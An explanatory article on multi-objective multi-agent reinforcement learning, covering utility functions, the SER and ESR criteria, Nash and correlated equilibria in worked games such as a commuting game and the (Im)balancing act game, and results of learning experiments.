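# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with multiple objectives: separate agents and internal sub-agents

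## Agents, objectives and utility functions

Multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies several learning programs, or agents, that act in a shared environment, affect one another's results, and have those results measured against more than one objective. Traffic control is a simple example, which Lin, He and colleagues (2025) use as motivation in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*. Two neighbouring intersections each have their own signal controller, which has to trade off throughput against fairness between its queues. Cars that leave one intersection join the queues at the other, so whether a controller can raise its throughput without reducing fairness depends on the other controller's signal plan.

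This subject draws on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which usually gives each agent a single score, and multi-objective reinforcement learning, which usually studies one agent with several scores. A related design puts several learners inside one agent, each with its own reward, and leaves the choice of action to a central part. Objectives can then conflict within a single decision-maker, as they can between separate agents in a multi-agent system. The two designs can look alike because both have several learners and several reward signals. The definitions needed to tell them apart start with a single learner and a single reward.

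### One learner, one reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for example, the water level in a reservoir) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and returns a reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

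Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The discounted sum of the rewards in one run is the return, and the value of a policy π is its average return:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t} \;\middle|\; \pi, \mu\right]$$

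Here rₜ is the reward at step t, 𝔼 is the average over all possible runs, and μ is the distribution of starting states. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that γ is chosen by the designer and is not a property of the environment. Two agents with different discount factors may well learn different policies for the same task.

Many learning methods use a finer quantity, the action value or Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total future reward a learner expects after taking action a in state s. An agent with accurate action values for the best policy only has to choose the action with the highest value in its current state. To learn these values, it starts with guesses. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the state it reached, and moves its old estimate slightly towards that sum. This update is based on the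 Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever follows. The split assumes that rewards add up, and some preferences over several objectives violate that assumption.

### Several learners

With several agents the standard model is the stochastic game. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a survey that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, define it by four parts:

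- a set of states S;
- a set of actions for each agent, which together make up the joint actions;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after a joint action in the current state;
- a reward function for each agent.

Every agent's reward depends on the joint action, so no agent can work out its best policy alone. A game is cooperative if all the reward functions are the same, and competitive if a win for one agent implies a loss for another. Mixed games have no such restriction. A normal-form game has a single state, in which each player makes one choice, and can be written as a table when there are two players.

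"Best" needs a new meaning here. An agent's best response is a policy that gives it the most while everyone else's policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which everyone already plays a best response, so that no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

$$V_i^{(\pi_i^{*},\,\pi_{-i}^{*})} \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}^{*})} \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i$$

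The subscript −i stands for all the agents except i. Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any predictable pattern, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite normal-form game has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise over their moves.

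A stable outcome can still be a poor one, and the textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022), two players who cooperate get −1 each, two who defect get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. Defecting gives each player one point more whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating.

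### Rewards as vectors

A multi-objective stochastic game differs from a single-objective one only in that each agent's reward function returns a reward vector, a list with one number for each objective. A commuter's vector might include money and time, while a reservoir operator's might include electricity produced, irrigation demand met and flood risk avoided. The value of a policy is also a vector, with the average return for each objective.

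Any two policies can be ranked if each has a single value, but often not if each has a vector of values, one per objective. For example, (3, 1) is better than (1, 3) on the first objective and worse on the second. Pareto dominance still ranks some pairs of vectors. One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, as (3, 2) dominates (3, 1). The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires specifying how much each objective matters.

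A utility function u makes that statement by turning a vector into one number. The simplest kind is linear, a weighted sum in which the weights are non-negative and add up to 1:

$$u(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_{d} w_d\, r_d$$

A threshold utility gives a fixed value if some objective reaches a required minimum, and zero otherwise. For a commuter who must be at work by nine, a very cheap trip that arrives at five past has no utility. Researchers generally assume only that utility functions are monotonically increasing, meaning that doing better on an objective never makes the user worse off. This assumption is enough to safely discard dominated policies.

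Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give several reasons not to apply u to the rewards at the start and learn from the resulting single numbers. The right weights may not be known when learning starts, or may change later. Users may be unable to express their preferences as a formula; Rădulescu and colleagues mention a patient who has to weigh the chance of a cure against side effects. A non-linear utility function also breaks the additivity that the Bellman equation depends on.

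The guide also argues that separate objectives make an agent's decisions easier to explain. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and its owner wants to know why it did not swerve. If the robot has one combined reward, the owner learns only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. If it has separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute either the robot's estimate of the risk or the weight it gives to bumping into a dog.

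When u is unknown during learning, the learner must produce a set of policies for the user to choose from later. A coverage set contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have, so it can be smaller when the designers know more about the user. If they know that the utility function is linear, they can use a convex coverage set, which needs a best policy only for every choice of weights.

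In an invented example, three policies have the values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But no weighted average of the objectives ranks (4, 4) first, because it always scores 4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5. A convex coverage set can therefore leave it out. Yet a user whose utility is the product of the two objectives would choose (4, 4), since it scores 16 and the others score 0.

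That user has another option if the agent may randomise. An agent that flips a fair coin before each run to choose between the first two policies gets (5, 5) on average, which dominates (4, 4). This example illustrates a general result that Hayes and colleagues use in the guide. With stochastic policies, mixtures from a convex coverage set are enough for every monotonically increasing utility function, so the much larger Pareto front is unnecessary.

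However, no single run of the coin-flipping agent produces (5, 5). Each run produces (10, 0) or (0, 10), and this user values both at 0. The coin flip is therefore an excellent policy if we average the returns before applying the utility function, but a worthless one if we average afterwards.

### Averaging before or after

The literature has two criteria, and they differ only in the order of two operations. Write **ρ** for the vector of discounted returns from one run. The scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion averages the vectors over many runs first and then applies the utility function:

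$$V_u^{\pi} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\rho} \mid \pi, \mu]\big)$$

The expected scalarised returns (ESR) criterion applies the utility function to each run first and then averages:

$$V_u^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\boldsymbol{\rho}) \mid \pi, \mu\big]$$

Röpke and colleagues illustrate the difference between ESR and SER with a commuter who cares about speed and comfort, and whose utility is the product of the two, p₁ · p₂. The commuter gets (0, 2) on the first day and (2, 0) on the second. Under ESR each day is worth 0 because one factor is 0, so the average utility is 0. Under SER we average the vectors first, which gives (1, 1), with a utility of 1.

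With a linear utility the disagreement disappears. If the same commuter gives both objectives a weight of one half, each day is worth 1 and the average is 1, while the average vector (1, 1) is also worth 1. This holds for any weights, because the weighted sum of some averages equals the average of the weighted sums:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\rho}] = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\rho}]$$

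With a linear utility function, averaging the result vectors and then applying the function gives the same value as averaging the utilities of individual runs. These two criteria can differ when utility is a product of two objectives. The product is high only when both objectives are high in the same run, and averaging the vectors first loses the information about which results occurred together. In *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) extend the linear result to games, showing that both criteria give the same equilibria when utilities are linear.

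The choice between SER and ESR depends on the application. The practical guide contrasts two employers. One accepts occasional lateness as long as a worker is usually on time, so the average over many trips matters and SER fits. The other fines every late arrival, so each trip matters individually and ESR fits. ESR also fits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

ESR is the harder criterion to learn under when utility is non-linear, because the utility of the total reward does not then equal the sum of the utilities of the individual rewards. The best next action can therefore depend on what the agent has already collected. The usual remedy, described by Vamplew and colleagues, is to add the history of past rewards to the state. In 2019 the survey reported no known work on ESR coverage sets. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) then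 proposed a set based on comparing whole distributions of returns instead of averages. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) adds a condition on the distribution of each objective taken separately, which guarantees a strictly greater expected utility for a large class of decision makers.

In normal-form games, by contrast, SER is harder to handle than ESR. Under ESR, applying each player's utility function to every cell of the table produces an ordinary game with single-number payoffs, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Under SER with non-linear utilities, a game may have no equilibrium. Few researchers had compared the two when the survey appeared, perhaps because game theorists had worked mostly with ESR and reinforcement learning researchers almost entirely with SER.

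### Whose reward and whose utility

When there are several agents, the reward vectors alone are not enough to describe the problem. In their survey, Rădulescu and colleagues classify problems by whether the agents all receive the same reward vector (team reward) or each receive their own (individual reward), and by whose utility counts. Under team utility all agents serve one interest, while under individual utility each pursues its own. Under social welfare, an outside party such as a government weighs the individual utilities, and possibly the reward vectors, and tries to steer the agents towards an outcome that is good overall.

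| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | Players in one football team | Friends who choose a holiday together | A city that balances pollution against fair waiting times |
| **Individual reward** | Left out | Commuters who each pay for their own trip | An auction whose organiser wants a good winning bid and fair payments |

The friends in the holiday example all get the same price, distance to the beach, hours of sun and nearby museums. They can still disagree about the holiday because they differ in how much they care about each of these.

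Two reward types and three utility types give six combinations, but the taxonomy has only five because Rădulescu and colleagues drop individual reward with team utility as unrealistic. Even if all the agents have the same utility function, it can give them different utilities when their reward vectors differ, and what is good for one may be bad for another. Their interests are still individual, so this case belongs under individual utility.

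In *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead treat the sixth combination as a real setting and cite a method for it, MO-MIX, in which agents train together and then act separately. Part of the dispute seems to be about terminology. If each agent applies a common function to its own vector, the argument for dropping the case holds. But if a single number for the whole group depends on everyone's vectors, the agents do share an aim, and the setting is close to social welfare. There is less disagreement about which case is hardest. Li and colleagues describe the general problem of individual utility functions as unsolved, because each agent's reward depends on policies that the others choose according to preferences it may not know.

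With a team reward and a team utility, all agents receive the same reward vector and judge it the same way, so none gains by acting against the others. In principle, a single agent that chooses everyone's actions at once can therefore replace the team, and coverage sets apply just as they do for one agent. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, or nearly ten million, and each additional agent multiplies that number by five.

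When agents have individual utilities, a single controller cannot choose for all of them because they have no shared standard for choosing. If they all receive the same reward vector, they still agree on which joint policies are Pareto-dominated and can rule those out together. With individual rewards, they may disagree even about this, since a joint policy can be the only Pareto-optimal one for one agent and a dominated one for another.

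### The commuting game

The survey's running example belongs to the setting of individual reward and individual utility. Two commuters make the same journey, and each takes either a taxi or the train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while the train costs 5 and takes 30. If both choose the taxi, they share it and pay 10 each. Payoffs are negative because commuters want to spend less money and time.

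The survey's authors do not fix the commuters' utility functions, and they note that the choice between SER and ESR arises here as well. One commuter may want to keep within a monthly budget and be on time at least 75% of the time, while another can never afford to be late. With linear utilities that choice makes no difference, so a few illustrative weights are enough to work the game through. A commuter can end up with only three different trips:

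| Trip | (cost, time) | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taxi | (−10, −10) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Taxi alone | (−20, −10) | −15 | −19 | −17 |
| Train | (−5, −30) | −17.5 | −7.5 | −12.5 |

Let the first commuter, Xenia, weigh cost and time equally. For Xenia, a shared taxi is worth −10, a taxi alone −15 and the train −17.5, so Xenia takes the taxi whatever the other commuter does. The second commuter, Yusuf, puts 0.9 on cost and 0.1 on time. For Yusuf, the train is worth −7.5, which is better than a shared taxi at −10 and far better than a taxi alone. So Xenia rides alone and Yusuf takes the train. Neither gains by switching, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium with these weights. Both commuters face the same prices and timetable, but they choose differently because they weigh cost and time differently.

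Changing the weights can change the equilibria. If both commuters put 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on time, each prefers to do whatever the other does, because the train gives a utility of −12.5, a shared taxi −10 and a taxi alone −17. There are then two equilibria without randomising, one where both take the taxi and one where both take the train. Both commuters are worse off on the train, but if only one switched to the taxi, that commuter would get −17. A commuter with a weight below 4/7 on cost always takes the taxi, one with a weight above 0.8 always takes the train, and anyone in between does what the other does.

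If the weights are unknown, one can still ask which outcomes are stable for some weights. Lin and colleagues use the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can improve one of its objectives by changing only its own policy without worsening another of its objectives. They prove that a joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for some choice of linear utilities with strictly positive weights. In the commuting game, all four combinations of choices qualify, because switching from taxi to train always saves money but takes longer, and switching back does the reverse. Predicting which combination the two commuters will choose therefore requires their utility functions.

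A planner might want to maximise the sum of Xenia's and Yusuf's utilities. (This makes the strong assumption that one point means the same to both.) Their utilities sum to −22.5 in the equilibrium. A shared taxi would give −20, the best total in the game, so a planner who controlled both of them would put them in one taxi. If they chose independently, Yusuf would get out and take the train. A planner without control over them could instead change how they split the fare. If Xenia pays 13 of the 20 and Yusuf pays 7, the shared taxi is worth −11.5 to Xenia and −7.3 to Yusuf. Both are then better off than in the old equilibrium, and neither has a reason to leave the taxi.

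### Sub-agents and an arbitrator

In the other arrangement, one agent contains several learners, and only the agent as a whole acts. Each of these learners, called a sub-agent, has its own reward. An arbitrator within the agent turns the sub-agents' preferences into one action. For instance, *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposes an arbitrator that adds up the values they report for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

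Yusuf alone could be such an agent, with one sub-agent that learns about cost and another that learns about time. The cost sub-agent would rate the train higher and the time sub-agent would rate the taxi higher, much as Yusuf and Xenia disagree. Two commuters can each travel a different way, but Yusuf is making a single trip and has to choose between the train and the taxi.

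## Two players who value the same payoffs differently

Xenia and Yusuf weighed cost and time with linear utilities, so SER and ESR gave them the same equilibria. With non-linear utilities, the choice between the two criteria can determine whether a game has an equilibrium. Rădulescu and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a small game called the (Im)balancing act game. Its two players always receive the same reward vector and differ only in how they value it.

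### The (Im)balancing act game

Each player chooses left, middle or right, numbered 0, 1 and 2. If s is the sum of the two chosen numbers, both players receive the payoff vector (p₁, p₂) = (4 − s, s). Player 1's utility is p₁² + p₂², which is high when most of the four points fall on one objective. Player 2's utility is p₁ · p₂, which is highest when the points are split evenly.

| Sum s | Vector for both players | Utility of player 1 | Utility of player 2 |
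|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | (0, 4) | 16 | 0 |

Under SER the players apply these functions to the average vector, which is (4 − m, m) if m is the average of s. Substituting this into the two utility functions gives

$$u_1 = 8 + 2(m-2)^2, \qquad u_2 = 4 - (m-2)^2$$

Both players therefore care only about the number m. Player 1 wants it as far from 2 as possible, and player 2 wants it to be exactly 2.

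We can now prove that no Nash equilibrium exists. Let x be the average of player 1's number and y the average of player 2's, so that m = x + y. By randomising, each player can reach any average between 0 and 2. Suppose that some pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Since 2 − x is also between 0 and 2, player 2 can choose y = 2 − x and get 4, its maximum. In an equilibrium player 2 must already be getting this, so m = 2 and player 1 gets 8. But player 1 could play only left, which makes m equal to y, or only right, which makes m equal to y + 2. These two values are 2 apart, so at least one is 1 or more away from 2 and gives player 1 at least 10. Player 1 would therefore change its strategy, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

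If the players take turns responding, their choices cycle. When player 1 plays left, player 2 answers with right, which gives (2, 2). Player 1 then switches to right and gets (0, 4). Player 2 answers with left, player 1 goes back to left, and player 2 returns to right.

Nash's theorem does not apply because its proof requires any mixture of two best responses to be a best response too. If player 2 plays middle, left and right are both best responses for player 1, each with a utility of 10. A coin flip between them averages their payoffs, (3, 1) and (1, 3), to (2, 2), which has a utility of 8, the lowest player 1 can get.

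### Valuing each play separately

Under ESR the players use the utilities in the table directly, and the game does have an equilibrium. Player 2 always plays middle, and player 1 plays left half of the time and right the other half. Every play then gives (3, 1) or (1, 3), so player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 3. If player 1 switched to middle, it would get only 8. If player 2 switched to left or right, it would get 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2.

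These strategies fail under SER because the average vector is (2, 2), which gives player 1 only 8, and player 1 could get 10 by playing only left. Under ESR, player 1 can randomise without losing points, and this stops player 2 from compensating for a predictable action. Under SER, randomising lowers player 1's score by two points because its plays cancel out in the average.

### A device that recommends actions

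Players who cannot settle on independent strategies may still be able to coordinate. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1974, a device draws a combination of actions from a distribution that the players know, then privately recommends to each player its own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by deviating from its recommendation while the others follow theirs.

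In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If they randomise independently in equilibrium, each gets 4⅔ on average. Both do better if a device recommends that both swerve half of the time and that only one swerves the other half, choosing each driver equally often. Each then gets 5¼ on average.

Under SER, Rădulescu and colleagues define two versions, which differ in the plays a player averages over. In the single-signal version, a player averages only over what may happen given the recommendation it received. This suits a signal that stays fixed for many plays, such as an electricity price that holds for an hour while appliances decide every ten minutes whether to run. In the multi-signal version, the recommendation changes from play to play, and a player averages over all the plays.

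The (Im)balancing act game has no multi-signal equilibrium, and the proof is nearly the same as before. Player 2 can ignore the device and bring the overall average to 2, and player 1 can ignore it and move the average away from 2.

A single-signal equilibrium does exist. In Rădulescu and colleagues' example, the device always recommends middle to player 2, and recommends left to player 1 with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. After either recommendation, player 1 expects a utility of 10 and cannot improve on it. Player 2 always receives the same recommendation, so it averages its payoffs over both of player 1's recommendations. The average is (2.5, 1.5), which gives player 2 a utility of 3.75. Switching to left would reduce this to 1.75, and switching to right would leave it at 3.75.

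That check covers only switches to another single action, which is all their definition requires. If player 2 may also randomise, it can play middle and right equally often, which gives (2, 2) and a utility of 4. The example then fails, but it works again if the device recommends left and right to player 1 equally often. Player 2 then already gets (2, 2) by obeying, and player 1 still gets 10.

This equilibrium works because the two players average over different things. Player 1 counts the result as (3, 1) or (1, 3), depending on its recommendation, while player 2 counts it as (2, 2). The weakness is that if player 1's recommendation really stayed fixed for many plays, player 2 would soon see that player 1 only ever played left, and would switch to right.

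### What simple learners did

Rădulescu and colleagues also had two learning programs play. They ran each experiment 100 times, with 10,000 single-play episodes per run. Each learner estimated a reward vector for each action, updated the estimates with a learning rate of 0.05, and used a numerical solver to find the mixed strategy with the highest utility. The learners also tried random actions at a rate that started at 0.1 and shrank by 0.1% per episode. In the runs with a device, both learners had to follow it for the first 500 episodes and could then choose freely.

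Without recommendations, the learners in the (Im)balancing act game never settled. They cycled mainly among (left, right), (right, left), and (middle, middle), all of which give (2, 2). With single-signal averaging and the 0.75/0.25 device, they returned to following the recommendations once exploration had faded. With multi-signal averaging, they drifted away from the recommendations, and player 2 gradually switched from middle to right to offset player 1's frequent choice of left.

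Player 2 kept obeying the 0.75/0.25 device even though its solver could have found the mixture worth 4, possibly because it explored too little. The exploration schedule produces only about 100 random actions per run, so player 2 tried right about 33 times. If its estimates started at zero, the estimate for right would still have been almost a fifth too low, which is enough to hide the gain. The runs are therefore weaker evidence that this device is stable than they appear.

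A second game leaves out the middle action. Without a device, the learners again did not settle, though player 2 got its preferred (2, 2) more often than player 1 got an extreme payoff. Under single-signal averaging, with a device that recommended all four combinations equally often, play matched the recommendations, with half of the plays balanced and half extreme.

In a third game the players do best by matching. Both get (4, 1) if they both play left, (3, 2) if they both play middle and (1, 3) if they both play right. Player 1 prefers left and player 2 prefers middle. Without a device, the learners ended on one of these three outcomes about 95% of the time, with average utilities of 13.98 for player 1 and 4.38 for player 2. A device that alternated at random between left and middle raised these to 14.99 and 5, mostly because it kept the players from ending on right or failing to match.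 (These figures average the utilities of single plays. The average vector, (3.5, 1.5), is worth 14.5 and 5.25.)

### Which utility functions guarantee an equilibrium

Of the two players in the (Im)balancing act game, player 1 is the one who causes the trouble. In their 2022 study of vector payoffs, Röpke and colleagues proved that an equilibrium under SER always exists if every player has a continuous and quasiconcave utility function. A function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two vectors is never worth less than the worse of the two:

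$$u\big(\lambda \mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}\big) \ge \min\{u(\mathbf{x}), u(\mathbf{y})\} \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

A player with a quasiconcave utility function values an average of two payoff vectors at least as much as the worse of the two. Linear functions are quasiconcave, and so is the product p₁ · p₂ when payoffs are not negative. The proof treats each mixed strategy as a single point in a continuous set of choices, then applies a known theorem about games with continuous choices. Quasiconcavity guarantees that any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, which is not true for player 1.

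The theorem's continuity condition excludes some realistic utilities. The commuter who must arrive by nine, for example, has a threshold utility, which is quasiconcave but jumps at the threshold.

Strict convexity, the opposite kind of curvature, gives no guarantee. For their counterexample, Röpke and colleagues give both players the utility p₁² + p₂² and the following payoffs, with player 1's vector first:

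| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
| **Player 1 plays B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

For both players, action A earns points only on the first objective and action B only on the second. A player who values extremes this strongly always does worse by mixing the two, so in any equilibrium each player would have to stick to one action. But in each of the four cells, one player gets 1 and could get 4 by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

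A game can have equilibria under both criteria but none in common. Röpke and colleagues construct a game with exactly one equilibrium under ESR, in which both players always play A. Under SER, each player's best response to an opponent who always plays A is to play A with probability 11/20 and B with probability 9/20, and the game has at least two equilibria in which one player always plays A and the other mixes in this way.

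If all payoffs are deterministic, every pure equilibrium under SER, meaning one in which nobody randomises, is also an equilibrium under ESR. Without randomising there is nothing to average, so both criteria give the outcome the same utility, and a player who has no better mixture under SER has no better single action either. A pure equilibrium under ESR may not be an equilibrium under SER, because a mixture can beat every single action under SER. It always is one if all utility functions are quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture is never worth more than the better of its parts. In that case, one can find every pure equilibrium under either criterion by applying the utility functions to each cell of the table and searching the resulting ordinary game.

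These conditions also explain why testing the 0.75/0.25 device against single actions was not enough. Player 2's utility is a product, which is not quasiconvex, so its best response may be a mixture. The matching game has a similar problem. If player 1 plays left, player 2 gets 4 from always playing left but about 4.08 from switching to middle one time in six, so both playing left is only approximately an equilibrium.

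Another way to restore the existence of an equilibrium is to let players randomise in more ways. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) lets a player draw one mixed strategy at random and keep it for the whole series of plays. The player applies its utility function to the average payoff vector of each possible series and then averages these utilities. With these hierarchical strategies, an equilibrium exists for all continuous utility functions.

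In the (Im)balancing act game, player 1 can flip a coin once and then play only left or only right for the whole series, while player 2 plays middle. Each series has an average payoff vector of (3, 1) or (1, 3), so the utilities are 10 and 3, as in the ESR equilibrium. Player 2 cannot improve on this without knowing the result of the coin flip. But if it can watch the first few plays and adjust, these strategies are no longer an equilibrium, so the theorem is of little use for agents that learn during the series.

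Lin and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by defining a Pareto-Nash equilibrium without reference to the players' actual utility functions. They prove that one exists in every finite game with vector rewards, including games with many states and many players. In the (Im)balancing act game, every pair of strategies is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because the two objectives always add up to 4 and no player can raise one without lowering the other. Any conflict between these two players comes from their utility functions.

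The same difficulty can arise even with a single objective, whenever a player values a gamble at something other than the average value of its outcomes, as people often do with risk. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026) analyses such players in two-action games. In fictitious play, each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action so far. The paper studies convergence to a modified Nash equilibrium and stresses that whether this equilibrium exists depends critically on how a player values randomising. It also reviews earlier work by Phade and Anantharam, who proved that a different learning method leads players with a psychologically realistic attitude to risk to a form of correlated equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium.

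### One player for each criterion

The two players can use different criteria. Röpke and colleagues give the example of a small gym in an apartment building, with a treadmill and some weights. Player 1 is a resident who drops in occasionally, and player 2 is a serious athlete. Each chooses cardio or lifting, and the two objectives are cardiovascular health and strength. If both want the same equipment, they have to wait, which makes the workout less effective.

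| | Athlete does cardio | Athlete lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident does cardio** | (4, 1); (4, 1) | (5, 1); (1, 4) |
| **Resident lifts** | (1, 4); (5, 1) | (1, 3); (1, 3) |

The resident's utility is p₁² + p₂. The resident judges each visit separately, so ESR fits. Cardio is worth 17 or 26 to the resident, depending on what the athlete does, while lifting is worth 5 or 4, so the resident always chooses cardio. The athlete's utility is p₁ · p₂. The athlete cares about the average over a long training programme, so SER fits. When the resident always chooses cardio, the athlete gets (4, 1) from cardio and (1, 4) from lifting, each worth 4. Splitting visits equally between them gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), worth 6.25. In the only equilibrium, the resident always chooses cardio and the athlete splits visits equally.

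If we wrongly applied ESR to the athlete, the alternation would be worth only 4, the same as always running or always lifting. We would then have no reason to expect a balanced programme, even though the athlete wants one. In this game, the non-linear utility under SER does not harm stability, because the product is quasiconcave and the resident has an action that is always best.

### Modelling an opponent with unknown preferences

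In the examples so far, we could calculate equilibria because we knew both utility functions. A real learner may see the other player's actions and payoffs but not know how that player values them. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it helps to model the opponent. The experiments used the same two utility functions in five games, three with equilibria and two without, and ran 30 trials of 3,000 episodes each.

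Their basic learner treats the opponent as part of the environment. A second learner estimates the opponent's current strategy from how often it chose each action over 100 interactions. More advanced learners also predict how the opponent will change its strategy next. They cannot calculate this change because it depends on the opponent's unknown utility function, so they fit a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the changes they observed over the last 50 steps.

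In the games with two attractive equilibria, when only one learner modelled its opponent, the results shifted towards the equilibrium that learner preferred. When both used the advanced method based on predicted changes, they easily reached equilibria and avoided the one that was worse for both. In an idealised version, where the agents knew each other's utility functions and strategies, they reached equilibria about 98% to 99% of the time.

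In the games without equilibria, most of the learners ended up at outcomes that favoured player 2. But when both players used the advanced method in the (Im)balancing act game, player 1 divided its plays about equally between left and right, and player 2 played middle. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that this resembles a correlated equilibrium, although the players received no recommendations about what to play.

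Despite the resemblance, the outcome is not stable under SER. Without a recommendation, player 1 has nothing to condition its average on. Its average vector is (2, 2), worth 8, and it could get 10 by playing only left. The learners may have kept to this outcome because each expected the other to react to any such move. The outcome would then be a compromise between players who look ahead, which is weaker than an equilibrium.

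### Telling the opponent what one will do

Players can communicate instead of guessing. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) studies two learners who take turns as leader and follower. The leader announces an action it must play, and the follower responds. In one protocol, each learner uses a single strategy for both roles, which pushes the two towards cooperation. In another, each has separate strategies for leading and following and can fully exploit what it hears. The experiments covered five games, with 100 runs of 5,000 plays each. Two of the games were adjusted so that their pure equilibria are exact.

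The cooperative protocol made learning moderately faster in games with equilibria. Under the self-interested protocol, in games with two attractive equilibria, each leader announced the action from its preferred equilibrium. Play therefore switched back and forth between the two, a pattern that was new, at least in games with vector payoffs. Röpke and colleagues call such a pattern a cyclic Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by leaving the cycle.

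Under SER a cycle can be much better than any constant choice. In one of their examples, both players get (10, 2) if they both choose A, (2, 10) if they both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Each player's utility is the product of the two numbers. If both always choose A, or both always choose B, the utility is 20. If they alternate together, the average payoff is (6, 6), which gives a utility of 36. Two players who randomised independently would sometimes fail to match, so they need some way to coordinate.

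Röpke and colleagues also let the leaders learn whether to announce anything. When self-interested learners played the games without equilibria, player 1 ended up communicating about 80% of the time and player 2 about 20%. Player 2 already gets its ideal (2, 2) without communication and can only lose by revealing its action. Player 1 benefits from communicating early on, before player 2 has learned the best response.

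Equilibria with unbalanced payoffs were harder to learn than balanced ones, a side result that may matter beyond these games. While a learner's estimates are still rough, a balanced payoff vector tends to look attractive because both objectives contribute to its utility. The learner may settle on it before it has learned the value of a more extreme one.

### From small tables to larger systems

The two-player (Im)balancing act game is a stochastic game with one state, so no learning method can reach a Nash equilibrium under SER in every stochastic game for all utility functions.

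Designers often compute the Pareto-optimal policies first and choose among them later, which is safe for a single agent with a monotonically increasing utility function. In *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, Mannion and Rădulescu (2023) questioned this approach for two players, using a payoff table. The players share the payoffs (3, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 3), and each has a utility of the form p₁ʷ · p₂¹⁻ʷ. Mannion and Rădulescu tested 101 values of w and 101 strategies for each player. For some pairs of weights, every equilibrium they found was Pareto-dominated, so keeping only the Pareto-optimal combinations would have discarded them all. With linear utilities, at least one equilibrium was always Pareto-optimal. The result covers only this table, and the grid may miss equilibria between its points.

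Hand-built tables don't show how often such cases arise in traffic control or electricity markets. The results of the learning experiments also depend on details of the setup. In the opponent-modelling study, the final outcome of a game without equilibria could depend on which algorithm player 1 used. In the communication study, a higher learning rate led the players more often to the equilibrium that was worse for both. Learners based on large neural networks, with noisy payoffs and many opponents, could behave differently again.

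Research on larger systems has so far made more progress with linear utilities. In Lin and colleagues' method for games with many states, the agents first explore without knowing any preferences, and approximate equilibria can then be computed for whatever weights the users choose. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states, and the method assumes access to an exact solver for Nash equilibria. Li and colleagues also use weighted sums, and they train neural networks. In 2020, Rădulescu and colleagues suggested that cyclic equilibria might replace Nash equilibria in games with many states and non-linear utilities under SER. A year later, the communicating learners produced cyclic equilibria in one-state games.

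## Opponents who compete over several objectives

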